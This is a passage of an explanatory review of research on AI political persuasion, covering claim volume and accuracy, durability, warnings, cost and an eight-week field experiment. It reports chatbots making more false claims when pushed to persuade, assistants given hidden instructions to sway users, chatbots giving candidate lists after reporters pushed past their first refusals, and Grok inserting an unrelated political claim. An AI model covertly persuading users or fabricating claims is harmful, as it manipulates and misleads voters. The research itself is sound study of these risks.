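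The number of claims explains some of the gains much better than others. The reward model led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it added, so it must mostly have been selecting for something else, such as more relevant claims or better timing. Hackenburg and colleagues also reasoned that, if information is what persuades people, AI could outdo even the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported an AI advantage over experts, though that advantage could also have other causes.

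Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84). 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its claims were also about 13 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those of the older, less persuasive version. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Imitation training made models about 5 percentage points more accurate but did not make them more persuasive.

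The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best settings. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. It averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the position. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them (30%) inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them (16%) inaccurate, in the average conversation.

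The false claims were probably not much more persuasive than the true ones. When the researchers compared settings with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it persuaded people no better than when they had told it to use facts. This second test is weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suggests in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

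If Rand is right, a persuader gains nothing from lying as long as it has enough true material, and most political positions have plenty of true facts in their favour. A chatbot could argue for the car ban using only correct figures and never mention the shops that closed. Positions with few true facts behind them are harder to argue for, but participants in these conversations evidently didn't notice enough of the false claims to stop being persuaded. A checkable claim gives people a reason they can inspect, but few will look up 22 claims after a nine-minute chat.

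This accuracy problem arises when someone tells a chatbot to persuade. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, by Tappin, who co-led the *Science* study, describes experiments in which people used ordinary chatbots to look into subjects such as crime rates, vaccine safety and immigration. They ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who had looked up nothing, and did about as well as people who had searched the internet. Chatbots can therefore inform or mislead, depending on instructions that the user usually can't see.

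### How long the change lasts

Persuasion that wears off within weeks can't entrench an opinion unless someone keeps renewing it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 16% of it would be left after two months and less than 1% after six. But a single follow-up can't show whether the fading continues or levels off.

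Changes in conspiracy beliefs have lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it, answering each person's evidence over three exchanges. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still just as low two months later. In a later experiment described by AIhub, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues found that such arguments also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests the effect came from the arguments rather than from any special faith in AI.

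It is unclear why this change lasted when opinions on political issues drifted back. A conspiracy theory rests on specific factual claims, and someone who learns that one of them is false may have no reason to believe it again. Opinions on tax or immigration also depend on values, and people constantly hear about these subjects from other sources, which may return them to their original views.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports further experiments on the conspiracy dialogue. In the first, with 1,290 people, the researchers removed the dialogue's features one at a time. In the second, with 903, some people got a single message instead of a dialogue, and others had a conversation about an unrelated subject. The unrelated conversation shows how much belief ratings would fall anyway. Some fall is expected because only people who rated their belief in the upper half of the scale could take part,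 and some of them will have given an unusually high rating that day.

People also differed widely around the average. Among participants in the first experiment who had the full dialogue, the standard deviation of belief ratings rose from 15.6 points before the dialogue to 24.6 after it. The entry rule had narrowed the range of the first ratings, which explains some of the increase, but the increase is also consistent with some people giving up their theory while others barely change their minds.

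### Results across studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. It found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. On average, language models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference.

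The average isn't very informative because the results varied so much between studies. About 76% of the variation between the estimates was beyond what chance would produce. Differences in the model, the subject and the form of the exchange together explained most of that variation, but with only 12 estimates, a few such factors can seem to explain a lot by chance.

The meta-analysis is also out of date, since its search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, the format that did worse than conversation in the *Science* study, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. It is reasonable to conclude that early language models wrote persuasive messages about as well as people did, but the estimates are little guide to how persuasive a conversation with a 2026 model would be.

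Tappin points out that results also differ because researchers compare chatbots with different things. Recent chatbots have a consistently large effect compared with no message, and a smaller one compared with a written message. The 9.4-point effect in the *Science* study is relative to no message. In a real campaign, many of the people a chatbot reached would otherwise have received a leaflet or an email, so the chatbot would add less than 9.4 points.

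### Warnings reduce the effect

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot more when they are warned that it might be trying to persuade them. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a few sentences before the conversation explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The others read no warning.

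In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model tried to move people away from their initial view, or in a random direction if they started near the middle. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that the warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. General trust in AI did not fall measurably.

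The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. Because the model usually argued against people's starting views, some of the change in their ratings would have happened without any persuasion, as extreme answers drift towards the middle. Suppose people moved 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and drift accounted for 2 points in each group. The warning would have halved the total movement but cut persuasion by two-thirds, from 6 points to 2. But people who have just read a warning may not want to admit that the chatbot changed their minds, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

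Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for. This made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The result is encouraging for users of a chatbot with a hidden instruction, because general suspicion may protect them even if they never learn what the instruction is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) similarly found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

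Both remedies need someone to deliver them. A government that wanted to entrench an opinion through a chatbot probably wouldn't warn its users, so the message would have to come from schools, newspapers or rival companies. Participants also read Orchinik and Rand's warning just before they talked to the model, and it might have much less effect on someone who had read it a year earlier. A warning could also make people resist a chatbot that was telling the truth. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this, and they note that the effect may be different when a conversation is about facts, as the conspiracy dialogues were.

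### What paid conversations cannot show

Few people would discuss an assigned political subject with a chatbot outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one assigned conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as two months of everyday use of a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade. The most persuasive conversations in the *Science* study were full of information, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these may be the conversations people are least willing to sit through.

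The chatbot also faced unusually weak opposition in the experiments, because it argued with one unprepared person and nobody from the other side replied. The effect faded after a month, perhaps partly because participants later came across opposing arguments, but the researchers did not record what they read or heard in the meantime.

People may change how they rate a statement without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested real actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. According to the newsletter The Commonplace (2026), conversations with an AI made people more likely to sign petitions and donate money, but the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour. If so, researchers can't predict from a 9-point shift in opinion how many people will act differently, and a chatbot that barely changes people's opinions might still change what they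 do.

Advice without a persuasive aim may not change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither conversation changed how much people chose to give. With about 150 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

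Finally, participants gave their ratings in confidence. In the town, the outcome depended on how many residents would speak against the ban in front of others, and a resident can change her survey rating by 9 points without telling her neighbours. The *Science* study did not observe participants' later conversations at home or at work, so it can't show whether they repeated the chatbot's claims, including the false ones, to people who had never talked to it.

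## AI compared with expert human persuaders and campaign advertising

Political parties have long employed canvassers, speechwriters and advertising firms, so a chatbot that shifts opinions by 9 points gives its owner a new advantage only if the owner couldn't already get the same result from them. An AI that only matches them makes persuasion cheaper. If it persuades better than they do, anyone without access to a good model will tend to lose arguments to those who have one.

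### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The most thorough comparison of AI with people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 and revised in November by several of the researchers behind the *Science* study. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant gave a 0–100 rating to a position on one of ten UK policy questions, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

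The human persuaders in the first experiment included random members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters had time for research and about an hour and a half of practice conversations, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI models still beat every group, leading the members of the public by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Skill varied little within each group, and no individual outperformed the AI.

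The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved people by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. It is unclear how much the coaching helped. The improvement looks like half a point compared with the earlier gap of 4.6 points. But uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind when compared only with AI conversations from their own experiment, which would make the improvement nearly 2 points. The second experiment had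 no uncoached debaters, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

### An AI held to human speed

The second experiment also included an AI that the researchers slowed to the debaters' pace. It had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply and keep its messages short. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If the target was 51 words per message and a model had averaged 61 over the first half of the experiment, its limit for the second half would be 41.

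| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters. It presumably knew as much about each subject as before and was still told to argue with information, but it could write far less. Over a typical six turns, an unrestricted AI would write about 1,760 words and a slowed one about 330. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense that it understood them fell by only 7.

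Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference between people and AI. This is better evidence that volume matters than the *Science* study provided, because the researchers restricted volume directly in these experiments.

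But they restricted length and speed together, so the tie can't show which mattered more, and a short message also leaves less room to explain each claim. The tie also doesn't show why making many claims is persuasive. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would be more worrying because false claims would then work as well as true ones. Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

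The chat rules also limited the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared replies could deliver many more claims per minute and might close part of the gap with AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* also bears on the objection that cheap persuasion cancels out when both sides have it. Even if both sides can use the best models, the companies that build them can favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

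### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment tested behaviour, on a subject the canvassers knew well. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave larger amounts on average.

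The sums were tiny, and the canvassers had to type, which is unlikely to be how they learned their trade.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants from all four experiments. Among 2,782 who had discussed policy five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

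About 14% of the AI's effect on opinion survived, more than the steady monthly fading described earlier would have left, so a small part of the change may be lasting. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations could maintain the rest of the effect.

### Elections in three countries

People may be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have rarely thought about. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. Each participant rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the candidates,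 chosen at random. The AI had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Science in Poland. Experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the countries' 2025 elections found shifts of about 10 points among voters who opposed the AI's candidate. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. The shifts in the US presidential race were perhaps smaller because Americans had heard so much about Trump that there was little new to tell them, whereas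 few people had firm views on psychedelics.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the US effect remained after a month. Far fewer people changed their voting intention than changed their rating. Rand, also a senior researcher on this study, said that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles reported a different voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle explains that the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they see their own.

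The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers had tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, although the advertising figure comes from different studies with different participants. The chatbot conversations also lasted about six minutes, while a typical campaign advertisement lasts 30 or 60 seconds. An advertisement that moves viewers by 1 point therefore gains 1 to 2 points per minute, compared with about 0.65 for the chatbot, so the conversations weren't a more efficient use of a voter's time. A long conversation may still achieve something that advertisements can't, because showing the same advertisement six times wouldn't multiply its effect by six.

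### Seven models against real advertisements

Chen and colleagues avoided that last problem by testing chatbots and a real campaign advertisement in the same experiment. Their first experiment, in August 2025, included 12,988 of the study's 19,145 participants. One issue was whether immigrants living in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The advertisement raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots.

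The other issue was a $15 minimum wage, but the advertisement against it failed to display. The researchers substituted a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. That gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots, but this comparison is less reliable than the first.

The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real advertisements. Better models may explain the change, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, 614 words in a typical conversation against 281. The earlier prompts had told the model to listen and build rapport, as a doorstep canvasser would. The extra words probably account for some of the improvement, given what happened when researchers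 slowed the AI down.

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared newer models, using 6,157 participants and no advertisement. Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half received the information prompt, with the same wording that had added 2.3 points in the *Science* study. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's side.

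| Model | Both prompts together | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude led in both experiments. Chen and colleagues rank Grok last, although it was practically level with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment. The ranking also depends on the prompt, since GPT-5 with the plain instruction did as well as Claude with the information prompt. The margins of error in the last two columns are wide, about 5 to 11 points either way. But the information prompt also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the larger first experiment, where the estimates are much more precise. GPT-4.1's effect there was 12.7 points with the prompt and 17.1 without it.

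This conflicts with both the *Science* study and the election experiments, in which the AI became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of the prompt varies by model, and that a ban on facts may make a model argue worse in general. They also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Urging the participant to do something specific, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. This doesn't establish that urging action persuades anyone, because a chatbot may do so only once the participant has started to agree.

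The result for the slowed-down AI is harder to dismiss, because the researchers didn't forbid the AI from using facts. Together, the results suggest that volume matters, but that telling a model to be informative doesn't reliably produce the kind of volume that persuades.

### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the study of petitions and donations mentioned earlier, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions for causes including proportional representation, pig welfare and opposition to facial recognition. An AI talked to each participant for about seven minutes, with instructions to win a signature without revealing that aim. To sign, participants had to give the campaign their name and email address.

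The conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had discussed a neutral topic. These effects are similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier experiments on face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier results vary widely.

The finding that effects on opinion did not predict effects on behaviour rests on few data points. The correlation between effects on support for a petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither figure rules out a moderate link, and the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from roughly −0.47 to 0.55. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions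 but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the techniques added 23.7.

A likely reason, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

This matters for the town with the car ban, where many residents oppose the ban but keep quiet. They only need a push to speak up, and a short conversation can apparently provide it. An AI could therefore help a silent majority speak or help a council keep it silent, depending on who instructs it. But signing a petition to protect trees in Britain carries little risk, and the experiments can't show whether the same push would work on someone afraid of the police.

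### Speech, friendship and the price of attention

The AI and human persuaders in these comparisons all worked in text. Debaters train to speak, and canvassers can use their voice, appearance and facial expressions. These may matter less than people expect, since *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites earlier experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. But none of the comparisons tested an AI against an expert speaking to people in person.

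The persuaders were also strangers, and in 14 minutes a stranger can't acquire the standing of a doctor or a neighbour of twenty years. It is unknown whether an assistant that someone has used every day for years would acquire some of that standing.

Outside a paid survey, the persuader must first find someone willing to listen, which costs money. The earlier study by Chen and colleagues estimated how much:

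cost per persuaded voter = cost of one contact ÷ share of contacts who change their view

The survey found that about 5 percentage points more people still supported the immigration policy a month after a conversation or a video. Recruiting someone to chat cost between $2.39, through a survey platform, and $3.68, through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Dividing by 0.05 gives a cost of $48 to $74 per additional supporter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version later published in a journal gives $48 to $75. Showing someone a video advertisement cost about 5 cents. The researchers assumed that the video would have only 1% of its survey effect in real life, so each additional supporter would cost about $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

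They made no such reduction for the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they had asked about advertisements, and the middle guess was 14%. The calculation comes out very differently when both methods lose the same share of their effect:

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
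| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement figure from the top row and the chatbot figure from the bottom row. There is some reason to treat them differently, since people who choose to chat are paying attention and many people ignore advertisements. But if advertisements keep even 14% of their effect, they are cheaper than a chatbot that keeps its full effect. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who gave a different answer about college fees and may still vote the same way.

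Chatbots were also harder to scale up. Meta showed one of the researchers' advertisements, which offered $1 for a conversation, to 8,253 people, and only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The survey platform had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbot conversations with all of them would have won over about 5,500 people.

Nearly all of the chatbot's cost came from recruiting people to talk to it. A company whose assistant people already use would pay only for the computation, which Chen and colleagues estimate at about 5 cents per conversation. With the same 5-point effect, each persuaded voter would cost $1, assuming users tolerated an assistant that repeatedly brought up immigration.

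## AI influence in everyday use

The estimate of $1 per persuaded voter assumes that an assistant people already use would be as persuasive as a chatbot in a paid survey. Joshua Kalla, who worked on that estimate, tested this assumption with Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the field experiment with the hidden instruction about universal basic income.

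### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot service with the usual features of ChatGPT or Gemini, such as web search, file uploads and a voice mode. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. People who already used another AI could bring a summary of their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so they would get used to the service before anything changed.

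In early August the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the participant's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary assistant, but the researchers assigned 632 of them to have a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

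Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion should be fairly easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to job losses from AI.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
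| Effect on opinion (five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Seemed biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The 95% interval for the hidden instruction's effect runs from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. Participants also answered one question about basic income every week, and their answers showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign that an effect was building up. Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant, but the experiment provides no evidence that small doses accumulate into a large change.

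### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

After five weeks, only a third of the participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the experiment. The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

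If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who did hear the argument should have moved about as far as those who had the open conversation. The researchers checked this by adjusting for the people the assistant missed. The hidden instruction raised the share of participants who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Assuming that it affected nobody else, its effect on those who heard the argument was

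0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The figure is 0.068 before rounding. The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the hidden instruction before this adjustment, and about five times after it.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, whereas participants might have heard the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with a natural opening in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, still only two-fifths of 0.36. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people who happened to be discussing money that day may differ from everyone else.

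Hearing the argument more often didn't measurably increase its effect either. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, versus 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the instruction had no larger effect on them. Repetition could still matter a little, because if every conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The difference would have been much larger if each conversation had been as powerful as the open one.

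The models could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations. A conversation with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could also select, moved them by 0.82.

Hidden instructions can also change users' opinions. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers tested this on the same service by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches towards evidence for that view. For the others, it had an instruction to be balanced. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine.

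The most likely remaining explanation is that passing remarks are weak arguments. In a typical conversation, sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words with the hidden instruction and 212 with the open one. This fits evidence from single-conversation experiments that the amount of information matters, since an assistant told to be discreet can't give much.

### What users noticed, and what the experiment leaves open

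Even this restrained instruction made people 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend the service or keep using it than people with the ordinary assistant. That is more than three times the effect on their opinion of basic income. A company that tried this would risk losing customers in return for very little influence.

So far, users have only said they would switch services. During the eight weeks, participants in the hidden-instruction group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the payments gave them a reason to stay. Switching also requires an alternative, which users don't have in a country whose government permits only one assistant.

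Velez and colleagues say their result could be too high because they paid people to use the service, picked an unusually easy subject and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They say the result could also be too low because they changed only the system prompt, while a determined company could use post-training to make its model more persuasive, or have it draw on biased sources. In addition, participants had used the service for only about four weeks before the persuasion started, and they had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

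The sample was also more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. The assistant argued against the view of every user who didn't begin neutral, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an assistant confirms what its users already think.

### How often people bring up politics

An assistant can discuss politics much more openly when the user raises the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

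These are percentages of conversations, not of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 100 in the ten weeks before an election. If 0.01% of conversations include a request for voting advice, there would be one request per 100 such users, so at most 1% of them would ask. If 0.51% are about elections, there would be about one such conversation for every two users. Both kinds of conversation are a small share of chatbot use, but a larger share of what people do to prepare for an election.

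Political use of AI rose sharply at the end of the campaign. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures.

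An earlier analysis, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, used data from April and May. Politics was the main subject of about half a percent of conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states with primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. Conversations about personal finance or world affairs did not rise in the same way, so elections evidently lead people to turn to chatbots.

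All these figures are for Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini. They also leave out AI answers that people see without starting a conversation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about 60% of Americans say they read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results.

### Advice before the 2026 midterms

Some voters let AI do much of the work of choosing candidates. David Rand, whose persuasion experiments are described in earlier sections, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked an AI which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics agreed with the result. Rand also warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases and describe candidates in ways that reflect them.

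Companies mostly tell their chatbots not to recommend candidates, but these rules were easy to get round. In McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters from NPR, the American public radio network, posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five refused at first. After two or three prompts, in which the reporters often claimed to be in a hurry, four gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates, while Google's Gemini kept refusing.

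None of the chatbots gave a list to the independent. They were matching candidates to preferences that the voter had already stated, which is more likely to confirm a vote than to change it. OpenAI objected that the test sought a particular response and didn't reflect normal use. That is probably right, given how rarely Claude users ask for voting advice, but the test does show that a refusal on the first attempt is weak protection.

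Errors about how to vote were common. In June, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models ordinary voters' questions about ten states, in English and Spanish. They judged 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish answers outdated or wrong in ways that could mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. The models were much better at resisting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about supposed election fraud, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time.

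These error rates are probably higher than a typical voter would encounter. The researchers picked states with recent rule changes or legal disputes, and they tested five of the six models through interfaces for software developers, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. But Bot Mutiny, an October study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, also found frequent errors. It reports that 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, and ChatGPT's about one time in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the test, but the nonprofit said it had found similar answers in Claude's web version.

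CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes earlier models made, but still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

A wrong deadline can keep a voter at home without changing what they believe, which makes the secret ballot a weaker means of correction. These errors look careless rather than deliberate, but someone could give the same kind of answer on purpose, and the Spanish results show that mistakes can affect some voters more than others.

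### Attempts to use AI for influence

The best-known case of a chatbot pushing a political claim on its users involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, it began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The episode shows that one edit can put the same claim into a great many conversations at once. Users noticed almost immediately because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions. No one has measured whether the remarks changed anyone's view of South Africa.

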